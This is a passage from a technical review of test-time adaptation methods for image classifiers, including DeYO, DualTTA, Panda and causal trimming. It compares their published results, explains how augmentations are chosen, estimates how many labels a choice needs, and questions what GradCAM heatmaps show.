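Suppose the two features are shape and background, and Δ = (0.6, −0.6) because a background that went with class +1 in training now mostly goes with class −1. With weights of (1, 1), an image with features v = (0.3, 1) scores 1.3 and an image with v = (0.9, 0.3) scores 1.2, so the network assigns both to class +1 with nearly equal confidence. But v·Δ is 0.18 − 0.60 = −0.42 for the first image and 0.54 − 0.18 = 0.36 for the second. Choosing images by entropy alone would slightly favour the first, even though learning from it makes the classifier worse.

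Computing Δ requires labels, so DeYO needs a substitute. It cuts the image into square patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps colours and local texture. It then measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class ŷ falls:

fall = p(ŷ | original) − p(ŷ | shuffled copy).

If a model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph and 0.30 for its shuffled copy, the fall of 0.60 suggests that the prediction relied on the arrangement of the parts. If the shuffled copy still gets 0.85, the fall is only 0.05, and the prediction probably relied on sky, sea or texture.

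DeYO adapts only on images whose predictions have low entropy and whose predicted class falls sharply in probability when the object is destroyed. It gives more weight to images with lower entropy or a larger fall. The test needs one extra forward pass per image. Shuffling patches worked better than shuffling single pixels or covering the centre of the image. Shuffling pixels also destroys the background, and covering the centre can fail to hide a large or off-centre object.

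The largest gains appeared where the background or colour misled the network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, and average accuracy on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50. ColoredMNIST is a two-class set of handwritten digits whose colours mislead the network in the test.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, worst group | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 64.90 | 20.05 | 18.0 |
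| Tent | 54.14 | 9.80 | 43.1 |
| MEMO | 50.47 | 6.23 | 23.9 |
| DeYO | 73.92 | 67.39 | 48.6 |

MEMO lowered performance on the worst-performing groups, probably because AugMix copies keep the misleading background or colour, so the copies agree on the wrong answer and the gradient step strengthens it. Another explanation for MEMO's low score on ImageNet-C is that it discards its updates after every image, while Tent and DeYO accumulate theirs. DeYO still led MEMO by 44.4% to 31.2% when the images arrived one at a time and the network was a ResNet-50 with a different type of normalisation.

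DeYO's criterion is wrong for tasks in which shape doesn't decide the label. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* that some predictions properly depend on texture or fine detail, and that DeYO adapts on only about 14% of ImageNet-C images. The model misclassifies about a third of those. Their method, DualTTA, compares each image with a patch-shuffled copy and a style variant, which it creates inside the network much as SICL does.

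DualTTA measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls on each variant and sorts the images with two fixed thresholds, 0.4 for shuffling and 0.7 for the style change. These invented images all start at 90% for their predicted class:

| Probability on style variant | Probability on shuffled copy | Falls (style, shuffling) | What DualTTA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 0.05, 0.70 | lowers the entropy |
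| 10% | 80% | 0.80, 0.10 | raises the entropy |
| 85% | 80% | 0.05, 0.10 | ignores the image |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80, 0.70 | ignores the image |

Raising the entropy makes the network less confident of a prediction that is probably wrong. The probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so only images with an initial confidence above 70% can end up in this group. The method thus targets confident predictions that depend on style.

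The sorting works fairly well. On 50,000 ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, 71% of predictions in the likely-correct group were right, and 82% of those in the likely-incorrect group were wrong. DualTTA used 25.8% of ImageNet-C images, nearly twice DeYO's share, and updated the network in the right direction on 77% of them, compared with 67% for DeYO.

The gains in accuracy are smaller. DualTTA scored 82.12% against DeYO's 77.98% on ColoredMNIST, 61.51% against 59.08% on Office-Home and 76.02% against 75.16% on PACS. Leaving out the likely-incorrect images lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points on these sets. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation, DualTTA reached 41.83%, below the 45.38% of EATA, an older method that selects images by entropy and avoids redundant ones.

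### What label-preserving copies leave in place

A tilted or recoloured version of a noisy photograph is still noisy. In *Panda*, Deng, Bao and colleagues (2026) object to label-preserving copies in general for this reason. They also object that the copies require a lot of computation, typically 63 extra passes per image, and can strengthen a bias towards certain classes. The first objection also applies to causal trimming, since damage that looks the same in every copy contributes little to the differences between them.

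The bias appears when noise or blur makes many different images resemble the same few classes. Deng and colleagues measure it by adding up the absolute differences between each class's average predicted probability and its true share of images. Suppose ten classes each make up 10% of the images, but the network gives frog 25% on average and the other nine 8.3% each. The differences are 0.15 for frog and 0.017 for each of the others, a total of 0.30.

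The 2025 preprint of *Panda* reports this distance for CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of damage. CLIP's class prototypes are encoded captions such as "a photo of a frog". Averaging over label-preserving copies reduced the distance for 4 kinds of damage and increased it for 11. One cause may be the common practice of keeping only the copies that CLIP classifies most confidently, which can favour the classes that the damage resembles.

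Panda estimates the effect of the damage from copies that no longer contain a recognisable object:

1. Take a batch of 100 test images and cut each into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Mix all 4,900 patches and assemble 10 new images from randomly chosen ones.
3. Run the image encoder on the 100 originals and the 10 patchworks.
4. Average the 10 patchwork representations into one vector n̄.
5. Replace each original representation v by d = v − βn̄, where β sets the strength of the correction, and classify d as usual.

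The score of class c, with prototype t_c, becomes d·t_c = v·t_c − β(n̄·t_c). Panda therefore subtracts the same penalty from a class's score for every image in the batch, and the penalty is largest for the classes that the patchworks resemble most. Suppose a noisy image of a lighthouse has similarities of 0.24 to the lighthouse caption and 0.25 to the castle caption, and the average patchwork has similarities of 0.20 and 0.23. With β = 0.7, the scores become 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.100 and 0.25 − 0.161 = 0.089, so the prediction changes from castle to lighthouse. The correction can remove a bias towards castle that the whole batch shares, but it can't fix an error specific to one image.

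Deng and colleagues support the subtraction with a theorem about a one-dimensional representation. It is the sum of a class signal with variance 1 and an independent damage signal with variance s², both normally distributed, and the sign of the class signal is the label. Without correction the accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π, which is 75% for s = 1. If the patchwork signal has the same variance as the damage, a correlation of r with it and none with the class signal, the corrected accuracy is

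1/2 + (1/π) arctan(1 / (s√(1 − r² + (β − r)²))).

The best choice is β = r. With r = 0.8 and s = 1, the square root is 0.6 and the accuracy rises to 82.8%.

The theorem is stated as a general improvement, but the formula gives one only if β is less than 2r. With r = 0.3 and β = 0.7, accuracy drops slightly, to 74.5%. The model also pairs each image with its own patchwork signal, whereas the algorithm subtracts one average from the whole batch. The argument therefore fits best when all the images in a batch have similar damage.

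Panda on plain CLIP reaches 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below the 62.2% to 63.7% of three methods that use 63 AugMix copies per image. Of these, TPT tunes the caption template, TPS shifts the prototypes and Zero combines the predictions of the most confident copies. Panda's headline result of 71.1% comes from combining it with Tent, which retrains the network on the stream.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
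|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 59.0 | 31.8 | 24.5 |
| TPT | 62.2 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Zero | 63.2 | 29.5 | 24.6 |
| TPS | 63.7 | 33.1 | 25.1 |
| Panda on plain CLIP | 61.6 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Tent | 62.8 | 35.7 | 25.3 |
| Panda with Tent | 71.1 | 38.4 | 28.2 |

On the other two sets, Panda on plain CLIP beat the three methods by 0.3 to 3.9 points. On 10,000 images, CLIP took 17 seconds alone and 18 seconds with Panda, while the three methods took 9 to 22 minutes. Adding Panda to each of the three methods improved it by 1.3 to 3.8 points, depending on the test set, so the two kinds of copy can be used together.

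Combining Panda with Tent gains 8.3 points over Tent alone on CIFAR-10-C, much more than Panda adds to plain CLIP. With Gaussian noise, Tent's bias grew over the stream and its accuracy collapsed after a brief rise, while the combination remained stable. Removing the bias before each update seems to help more than removing it from the final answer.

These gains are somewhat optimistic because Deng and colleagues tried ten values of β from 0.1 to 1.0 for each combination and reported the best result (oracle selection). However, a wide range of values helped. Zhang and colleagues chose MEMO's step size and other settings using four kinds of damage not used in the final test. Panda's patchworks need a varied batch, since shuffling patches within single images gave clearly lower accuracy.

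Patchworks can be used to choose images, as in DeYO, or to correct representations. Deng and colleagues compared the two uses within the same adaptation procedure. Correction reached 68.3% accuracy against 65.5% for selection on CIFAR-10-C, and 43.3% against 38.0% on CIFAR-100-C, but only 29.4% against 29.0% on ImageNet-C. All three datasets contain artificial damage, which affects every patch. These results may not carry over to ImageNet-R, which includes drawings, because a drawing's style is partly in the object's outlines, and shuffling breaks those up.

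### What each method needs

These methods can't be ranked by their published scores, because the experiments use different networks, test sets and ways of choosing settings. Their requirements are easier to compare. Methods that use label-preserving copies need someone to judge which changes leave the label unchanged, and Liu and colleagues list this need for prior knowledge as a limitation of causal trimming. Patch shuffling instead needs someone to judge that the label depends on how the parts fit together. The extra computation listed below is per test image, in addition to the ordinary forward pass.

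| Method | Needs | Extra cost | Assumes | Fits when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal trimming (TACT) | one image | about 128 passes and a matrix decomposition | the copies vary only non-causal features | the cause of the shift is known and speed matters little |
| MEMO | one image; access to the parameters | 64 passes and a gradient step | the copies favour the right class on average | images arrive singly and differ in their shifts |
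| TeST | 64 to 512 images from the new source; access to the parameters | two short training runs in advance, then none | the teacher's labels are mostly right | a new source will stay in use for some time |
| CI-TTA | one image | 100 passes | slight bending keeps the class, and confident predictions are more often right | the parameters must stay fixed, especially with sketches |
| SICL | a batch | about 40 nearly complete passes | a right answer survives style changes but not content changes | users need a reliable confidence score |
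| DeYO | a stream of images; access to the parameters | one pass, and a gradient step on selected images | shape decides the label | backgrounds or colours mislead the network |
| DualTTA | batches; access to the parameters | two passes, and a gradient step on selected images | shape decides the label and style doesn't | DeYO would discard too many images |
| Panda | a varied batch with similar damage | about a tenth of a pass | patches carry the damage but not the object | noise, blur or weather affects the whole batch, ideally together with Tent |

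## Choosing the augmentation

These methods all need augmentations chosen in advance, and that choice can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. On Camelyon17, replacing stain changes with RandAugment raised causal trimming's accuracy from 70.17% to 79.71%. Replacing causal trimming with T3A, the next-best gradient-free method on that dataset, changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

Liu and colleagues want copies that vary a lot in non-causal directions and very little in causal ones, since trimming removes whatever varies most. Their advice for finding such copies comes to four steps:

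1. Study how the data came about, and list what could differ between the training data and the new data, such as microphones, laboratories or drawing styles.
2. Work out which features decide the label.
3. List augmentations that change the first and leave the second alone. For ordinary object recognition they suggest starting with AutoAugment and RandAugment, which mostly preserve an object's shape.
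4. Treat the augmentation as one more setting to search over, along with the number of copies n and the number of removed components m, and try the candidates on a small labelled sample of the new data.

They call the fourth step the most effective way to choose, but they don't say how small the sample can be.

Their comment dataset illustrates the first three steps. The task is to detect toxic comments, and in the training data toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups. Liu and colleagues noticed that a comment tends to mention only one group of each kind, for example women or men. They had ChatGPT write 20 neutral sentences for each of four kinds of group (gender, sexuality, religion and race), with each sentence naming all the groups of its kind. They then put a random sentence before or after the comment. The added sentence changes which groups the comment mentions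 without changing its toxicity.

### Three augmentations on four test sets

Liu and colleagues ran causal trimming with three augmentations on each of the image test sets. Jitter here means random changes in stain intensity for Camelyon17 and in colour for the other three. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Augmentation | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
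| No adaptation | 22.74 | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Stain or colour jitter | 31.14 ± 1.69 | 70.17 ± 0.05 | 41.78 ± 0.01 | 61.88 ± 0.11 |
| AutoAugment | 27.61 ± 2.25 | 72.04 ± 0.12 | 43.29 ± 0.07 | 63.33 ± 0.10 |
| RandAugment | 32.19 ± 1.26 | 79.71 ± 0.07 | 43.59 ± 0.02 | 62.99 ± 0.10 |

Colour jitter didn't change accuracy on ImageNet-R and lowered it by 1.09 points on ImageNet-V2. If Liu and colleagues tuned n and m for these runs as they did for the main results, then no setting in their grid made it help. AutoAugment's ImageNet policy also consists mostly of colour and tone operations, yet it raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.46 points. Part of the difference may come from operations such as Equalize and Posterize, which alter texture and shading more drastically than a colour shift does. The experiment didn't test the operations one at a time, so we can't tell from this table.

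Liu and colleagues conclude that AutoAugment and RandAugment consistently improve on no adaptation. All eight scores are higher, but RandAugment's gain on ImageNet-V2 is 0.02 points, or two photographs, which is well within the variation between runs.

On Birdcalls, RandAugment scored about a point higher than colour jitter, a difference that could easily be luck given spreads of 1.3 and 1.7 over ten runs. The result is still surprising, because some of RandAugment's operations shift a spectrogram up or down, which changes the pitch of the call, and pitch helps identify the species. Someone following steps 1 to 3 would probably have ruled out RandAugment.

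Choosing the augmentation from knowledge of the shift worked worst on Camelyon17, where RandAugment beat stain jitter by 9.5 points even though stain jitter imitates the main known cause of the shift. The general recipes won only with the modified method that keeps the first principal component. Liu and colleagues suspect that this component holds causal features. Overall darkness may be one of them, since crowded tumour nuclei stain dark and several RandAugment operations make an image lighter or darker.

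The comparison is also uneven because Liu and colleagues report the keep-the-first variant only for AutoAugment and RandAugment, and it might have helped stain jitter too. A user with no labelled tissue patches would have run the standard method with RandAugment and harmed the classifier.

### Networks that already trained on the same alterations

Many developers can alter their training images as well as their test images, and trimming may not help further once they have. To test this, Liu and colleagues retrained their networks with the same augmentations that trimming uses (jitter for Birdcalls and Camelyon17, added sentences for the comments). The ImageNet network was trained with AutoAugment from the start, so its two scores are the same as in the AutoAugment row above. The score for the comments is the lowest accuracy for any group.

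| Training and adaptation | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | Written comments | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 22.74 | 62.31 | 55.38 | – | – |
| Plain training, then trimming | 31.14 | 70.17 | 71.80 | – | – |
| Augmented training | 29.86 | 74.09 | 64.60 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Augmented training, then trimming | 30.57 | 77.27 | 68.84 | 43.29 | 63.33 |

Trimming still helps in every column, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the two methods work well together. But the gains are much smaller than on plain networks. Trimming adds 3.2 points on Camelyon17, down from 7.9, and 0.7 points on Birdcalls, which is less than the spread between runs. On the comments, the combination scores 3 points below trimming alone.

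A likely reason is that augmented training already teaches the network to ignore much of what varies between the copies. The copies then differ less, but principal component analysis still returns a top direction, which is more likely to contain something useful. On Camelyon17, stain jitter helped more during training (11.8 points) than during use (7.9 points), but adding it to training requires having the training data and being able to retrain.

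The ImageNet results don't settle whether it is better to make test-time copies with an augmentation that the network wasn't trained with. The network trained with AutoAugment gained more from RandAugment than from AutoAugment on ImageNet-R (1.76 points against 1.46) but less on ImageNet-V2 (0.02 against 0.36).

### How much tuning the published scores contain

All these scores come from oracle selection. Liu and colleagues tried eight values of n and 16 of m, which gives 128 combinations per augmentation and up to 384 across the three. Following a published recommendation, they also used oracle selection for the competing methods, but those had fewer settings. Among the gradient-free methods, LAME had nine combinations, T3A about six and FOA two.

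Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, object that the practice makes scores too optimistic, because real users have no test labels. They also object that it gives methods with more settings more chances to score well.

The choice of augmentation makes the reported gains more optimistic only on the two ImageNet sets. For these, Liu and colleagues report whichever augmentation did better, which was RandAugment on ImageNet-R and AutoAugment on ImageNet-V2. A user who had to choose one augmentation for both in advance would have gained 1.46 points on ImageNet-R and 0.36 on ImageNet-V2 with AutoAugment, or 1.76 and 0.02 with RandAugment. On Birdcalls and Camelyon17, the main results use jitter, although RandAugment did better on both.

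The ± figures don't cover this kind of luck. They measure how much the score varies when the software draws new random copies of the same test images, but the score would also vary with a new set of 10,000 photographs. Suppose trimming changes whether the answer is right on 5% of images. The measured gain on 10,000 images then has a standard error of √(0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. If someone tries ten useless settings whose errors are independent, the best will appear to gain about 1.5 standard errors on average, or 0.34 points, which is close to the reported gain of 0.36 on ImageNet-V2.

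The 1.76-point gain on ImageNet-R easily passes the same test. With 30,000 images, the standard error is 0.13 points, so the gain is more than 13 standard errors.

### How many labels a choice takes

A user could choose between the two options with a small labelled sample instead of the oracle. The sample size needed depends on the gap between the options' true accuracies and on d, the share of images on which exactly one option is right. All other images count equally for both options, so they don't help distinguish the two.

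The gap measured on a labelled sample has a standard error of about √(d / labels). If the true gap is to be twice that error, then

labels = 4d / gap².

A sample of this size favours the better option about 98% of the time. With a quarter as many labels, that would fall to 84%. The values of d in this table are assumptions.

| Choice | Gap | Assumed d | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment or RandAugment on ImageNet-R | 0.3 points | 5% | about 22,000 |
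| RandAugment or no adaptation on ImageNet-R | 1.76 points | 5% | about 650 |
| RandAugment or stain jitter on Camelyon17 | 9.5 points | 20% | about 90 |

In the first row, the options differ on about 1,100 of the 22,000 images, and the better one is right on roughly 583 of those, compared with 517 for the other. With 100 labels, they would differ on about five images, so choosing between them would be close to a coin toss. A wrong choice lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, so it makes sense to stop comparing once the remaining gaps are too small to matter.

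In an experiment consistent with this arithmetic, Cygert and colleagues tuned six gradient-based adaptation methods on ResNet-50, choosing each method's settings with either 100 random labels from the test set or all of them.

| Method | ImageNet-R, 100 labels | ImageNet-R, all labels | ImageNet-V2, 100 labels | ImageNet-V2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 36.17 | 36.17 | 58.72 | 58.72 |
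| Tent | 38.40 | 38.92 | 57.69 | 58.89 |
| EATA | 42.03 | 43.09 | 58.18 | 58.93 |
| SAR | 41.31 | 41.94 | 58.33 | 58.90 |
| RMT, without source data | 40.64 | 40.97 | 58.40 | 58.75 |
| AdaContrast | 38.86 | 39.53 | 62.17 | 62.28 |
| MEMO | 40.49 | 40.83 | 62.32 | 63.20 |

On ImageNet-R, 100 labels were enough to come within about a point of the best settings. On ImageNet-V2, four of the six methods could gain at most 0.2 points even with every label, and with 100 labels they all did worse than the unadapted network. A user can guard against this by including "no adaptation" among the candidates and choosing another only if it gives a clear gain.

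The comparison can also take fewer labels than the formula suggests. When two options predict the same class for an image, its label doesn't help compare them, so the user can run both on a large unlabelled sample and have people label only the images on which the predictions differ. In the second row of the label table, that reduces 650 labels to about 33, or somewhat more because the predictions can also differ when both are wrong. In a two-class task like Camelyon17, exactly one option is right whenever their predictions differ, so the unlabelled run gives d directly.

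The formula assumes that images are independent, but patches from one slide share a patient, a staining session and a scanner. Ninety patches from a single slide therefore mostly show how the options perform on that slide. A standard correction multiplies the number of labels by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of patches per slide and ρ is the correlation between patches of the same slide. With ten patches per slide and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 90 labels become about 250. Spreading the labels over more slides and patients is better than adding patches from the same slides.

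It also assumes that accuracy is the score. Birdcalls is scored by macro F1, which depends heavily on rare species, and a random sample may contain one clip of a rare species or none. And it covers only one comparison, whereas a search over 384 combinations is more likely to find one that scores well by chance. Fixing n at 128 and m at 1 leaves only the augmentations to compare, and the user can then vary m for the best one. A second labelled sample that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased estimate of the gain.

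### Choosing without labels from the new source

Sometimes there are no labels. After training more than 85,000 networks, Wiles and colleagues still described how to choose augmentations without exhaustive trials as an open research question, though several partial answers exist.

Ilse and colleagues choose from the training data alone, provided that it comes from several known domains. They call their algorithm Select Data Augmentation, and it has three steps:

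1. Divide the images from all the training domains into a training part and a validation part.
2. For each candidate augmentation, train a classifier to predict the *domain* of an image, altering its training images with that candidate, and record its accuracy on the validation part.
3. Pick the candidate that gives the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within the standard error of it.

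If a classifier trained on randomly recoloured images can no longer tell the domains apart, then colour carried much of the information about the domain, and randomising it weakens the false link between domain and label. Ilse and colleagues considered brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scale, shear and two kinds of flip, then trained the label classifier with the augmentations they selected.

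| Data | Selected | Plain training | Selected only | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, domains differ in rotation | rotation | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Handwritten digits with misleading colours | hue, translation | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

The 74.1% accuracy on the coloured digits is close to the 75% limit for a classifier that relies on shape, because the task's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. On PACS most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

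On two of the three datasets, using all the candidates was worse than using none (last column), which is a reason for caution about Akbar and colleagues' idea of applying every outcome-invariant alteration at once. Ilse and colleagues found that random rotation alone drastically reduced performance on PACS. A rotated dog is still a dog, but animals and people in pictures are usually upright, and networks make good use of that.

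The algorithm doesn't use the label, so it would select an augmentation that turned every image plain grey, because that would reduce domain accuracy to guessing. An augmentation can damage some of the label's features and still help. In Ilse and colleagues' simulation with five features of each kind, augmented training still beat plain training as long as it altered at least three of the five domain features. Even so, a person has to vet the candidates first, as in step 3 of Liu and colleagues' procedure. The algorithm also needs training data with at least two domains, which ImageNet doesn't offer. A natural extension would be to use the training photographs as one domain and the unlabelled new images as the other, but Ilse and colleagues didn't test it.

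Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022), in *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, let a network choose separately for each image. Their method, DynTTA, puts a small network in front of a frozen classifier. For an image x, it outputs a strength m_k and a weight w_k for each of about 50 operations O_k, including rotation, contrast, sharpness and many filters that remove coarse or fine detail. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier receives the blend

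x̂ = w₁O₁(x, m₁) + w₂O₂(x, m₂) + …

Every operation is differentiable, so the ordinary classification loss on labelled training images can train the small network to select alterations that make an image easier to classify. In what Enomoto and colleagues call the blind setting, they distort those training images with AugMix and similar methods, and do not train the small network on the shift they use to test it.

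DynTTA raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.17% to 37.48% with ResNet-50, but by only 0.29 points with DeiT, a vision transformer. An earlier method that picks the best of 12 alterations for each image gained 0.01 points with ResNet-50 and lost 1.18 with DeiT. URIE, which repaints the whole image with a neural network, gained more on ImageNet-R than DynTTA did (2.00 points with ResNet-50 and 1.61 with DeiT). But it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 for DynTTA.

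DynTTA selects augmentations that make an image easier to classify, while causal trimming needs augmentations that expose what the network should ignore. A second use of DynTTA is closer to what causal trimming needs. Enomoto and colleagues run a small sample of images from the new source through DynTTA, average the weights it assigns to each operation, and rank the operations. They reason that the shift is the reverse of the top-ranked operations. If smoothing ranks high, for example, the new images probably contain a lot of fine detail, and the classifier should train on images with extra fine detail.

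Enomoto and colleagues tried this on PACS, training ResNet-50 on one style and testing on the others. Accuracy averaged 55.67% with plain training, 58.62% with the 13 operations that come with AugMix, and 62.10% with nine standard operations plus four estimated ones. Estimating the operations requires no labels from the new source, so they could also be candidates for test-time copies, though the team used them only for retraining.

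Another approach is to score each candidate with a proxy for accuracy computed from the network's own outputs. Cygert and colleagues tested several proxies, and each failed badly in at least one case. When they chose the settings with the lowest entropy, Tent reached 1.52% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 17.97% for the unadapted network. This proxy fails because collapsed networks also have low entropy. When they chose the settings whose predictions agreed best across altered copies of the images, AdaContrast reached 15.00% on ImageNet-R, compared with 36.17% without adaptation.

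Agreement was a fairly good selection criterion for methods that minimise entropy, but a poor one for methods that train on agreement. Cygert and colleagues advise against judging a method by the quantity it optimises. This probably rules out agreement between copies as a criterion for causal trimming, because removing the directions along which the copies differ makes them agree by construction. The criterion would tend to favour the largest m available.

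Labelled source images were a more dependable guide. Checking that the adapted network still does well on them clearly separated working settings from collapsed ones, although it usually did not identify the best one. With causal trimming, a small drop in performance on source images may only mean that trimming has removed a background cue that was helpful there, while a large drop suggests that it has removed causal content.

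Borrowing settings from another test set is less safe. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that the adaptation method CoTTA did better with its default learning rate than with one tuned on ImageNet-C, while two other methods improved with the borrowed rate. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) also found tuning difficult in medical image segmentation, where entropy and agreement fluctuated so much under shift that tuning by them gave unstable results across medical centres.

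Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that no stand-in computed from unlabelled data can identify the best option in general. If two equally likely situations produce exactly the same unlabelled evidence but have different best options, any rule for choosing an option is wrong at least half the time on average, however much unlabelled data it has.

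Unlabelled images can't always show which augmentation to use. Suppose a network receives photographs of red and brown birds from one of two regions, and the photographs look the same in both. In the first region the colours belong to two species, and in the second to the males and females of one species, so colour jitter is harmful in the first and useful in the second. A rule that sees only the photographs must choose jitter with the same probability p in both regions. It is right with probability 1 − p in the first and p in the second, which averages to one half. Someone who knows the birds could settle the question, as could a handful of labels.

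Jhawar and Wang's experiments also show that the best choice can depend on the order of the images, which a summary of them can leave out. They compared five options, no adaptation and four existing adaptation methods. Presenting the same images in a different order changed which option was best in 157 of 270 cases on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126, which shows 126 kinds of object in several styles. A selector that ignores order can't respond to these changes. One that also tracked how the network's outputs drift over the stream came within 0.31 points of the best option on CIFAR-100-C, against 1.17 for an earlier selector without that information. Under more random conditions the advantage vanished (0.34 against 0.21).

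Their theory gives another reason to keep "no adaptation" on the list. In a two-class model with one feature, the classes have means −μ and +μ and standard deviation σ, and the whole distribution shifts by δ. Adaptation moves the decision threshold to the mean of b unlabelled examples. This helps only when δ exceeds roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√b, which is 0.22 for μ = 2, σ = 1 and b = 100. For smaller shifts, noise in the estimated correction does more damage than the shift.

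### Classes that lose while the average rises

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on particular classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) examined this for random cropping, which trains a network on a random part of each image. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with crops covering at least 8% of the image, the usual minimum, and with crops covering at least 60%.

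| Smallest crop | All 1,000 classes | The 50 hardest-hit classes | The other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of the image | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
| 60% of the image | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |

The strong setting is 2.1 points better overall but 5.2 points worse on the 50 classes. Some of the loss is an artefact of the labels. ImageNet has near-duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and strong cropping can change which of the two names the network predicts. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted every plausible label as correct, the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37.

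The remaining losses come from classes that the augmentation makes look alike. A tight crop of a car may show just a wheel, and the network learns to label it a car. It then labels photographs of wheels as cars, which lowers accuracy on "wheel". The augmentation therefore needs to be weaker for "car", not for "wheel". An earlier method removed the augmentation from the hardest-hit classes, and in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison this cut their accuracy to 43.02%. Weakening it instead for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives raised accuracy on the hardest-hit classes to 56.34% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points.

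With RandAugment and colour jitter, the affected pairs often differed in colour or texture. These experiments concern training, but causal trimming with the same recipes probably carries a similar risk, because it removes the directions along which colour and texture vary. Two bird species that differ mainly in plumage would then move closer together. Liu and colleagues report a worst-group score only for the written comments, so their image results don't show whether this happens. ImageNet-V2 is also too small to measure the effect reliably for each class, because it has only ten photographs per class and a single image changes a class's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

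In a medical task, the two kinds of error also have different consequences. In an invented sample of 500 tumour patches and 500 normal ones, a network correctly identifies 400 tumour patches and 220 normal ones before adaptation, an accuracy of 62%. After adaptation, it correctly identifies 320 tumour patches and 480 normal ones. Accuracy rises to 80%, but the network now misses 180 tumours instead of 100. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend counting false negatives and false positives for each class and comparing them with those of a network trained on milder augmentation.

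### Signs of a bad choice

Several of these failures are visible without any labels from the new source, so it makes sense to look for those first.

| Failure | How it shows | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The copies change the label | People who see only the copies often give a different label from the original's | about 50 copies and someone who knows the task |
| The software's strength scale differs from the published one | The same N and M produce visibly stronger or weaker copies | a few images |
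| There are too few copies to find stable directions | Many predictions change when the software draws new random copies | unlabelled images |
| The network already ignores the alteration | The copies' representations nearly coincide, compared with the differences between images | unlabelled images |
| Trimming removes too much | Accuracy on held-out images from the original source falls steeply as m grows | source labels |
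| The copies miss the shift | The score stays close to that of the unadapted network at every m, as with colour jitter on ImageNet-R | target labels |
| The first component holds causal content | Accuracy drops at m = 1 and recovers when the first component stays, as with RandAugment on Camelyon17 | target labels |
| The winner won by luck | Each half of the labelled sample favours a different augmentation | target labels |
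| The sample is too narrow | The gain varies widely between slides, cameras or recording sites | target labels from several of each |
| Some classes pay for the others | A class's false negatives or false positives rise while the average improves | target labels, counted by class |

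## Do the gains show that the model relies on object shape?

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to what the augmented copies of an image have in common. They write that AutoAugment and RandAugment keep an object's structure and shape, which they call the key causal features, while altering less essential ones. Trimming removes the directions along which the copies differ, so it should preserve shape. The trimmed network labels more images correctly, which could mean that its predictions now rely more on shape.

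A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on object shape. Suppose shape adds 1 to the correct class's margin over its nearest rival, texture adds 1 and colour subtracts 3. The margin is −1, so the network answers wrongly. If trimming removes the colour part and half of the shape part, the margin becomes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the network answers correctly, but shape's share of the supporting evidence falls from a half to a third.

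Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and drew heatmaps for a selection of images. They do not report measuring shape bias, or destroying the shapes and comparing the network's losses before and after trimming. The claim that predictions rely more on shape after trimming is therefore an inference, and the heatmaps are the only direct evidence for it.

### The heatmaps

GradCAM locates the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. It calculates how the score of the predicted class would respond to changes in the vector for each image patch, then overlays the result on the image as a heatmap. Liu and colleagues made these heatmaps for ImageNet-R images before and after trimming.

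After trimming, the map for a snowbird no longer highlights the surrounding branches, the map for a white shark stays on the animal instead of spreading over the background, and the map for a scuba diver highlights the sea less. The brightest region becomes the beak for a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, and the nose cone for a space shuttle. Liu and colleagues conclude that trimming "enhances attention on core causal features."

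A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image, but not what kind of evidence it is. The network divides a 224-pixel image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a square that covers a lorikeet's beak contains its outline, colour and surface, any of which the network could be using. In the meerkat example, Liu and colleagues credit the animal's "banded pattern and body", and a banded pattern is texture.

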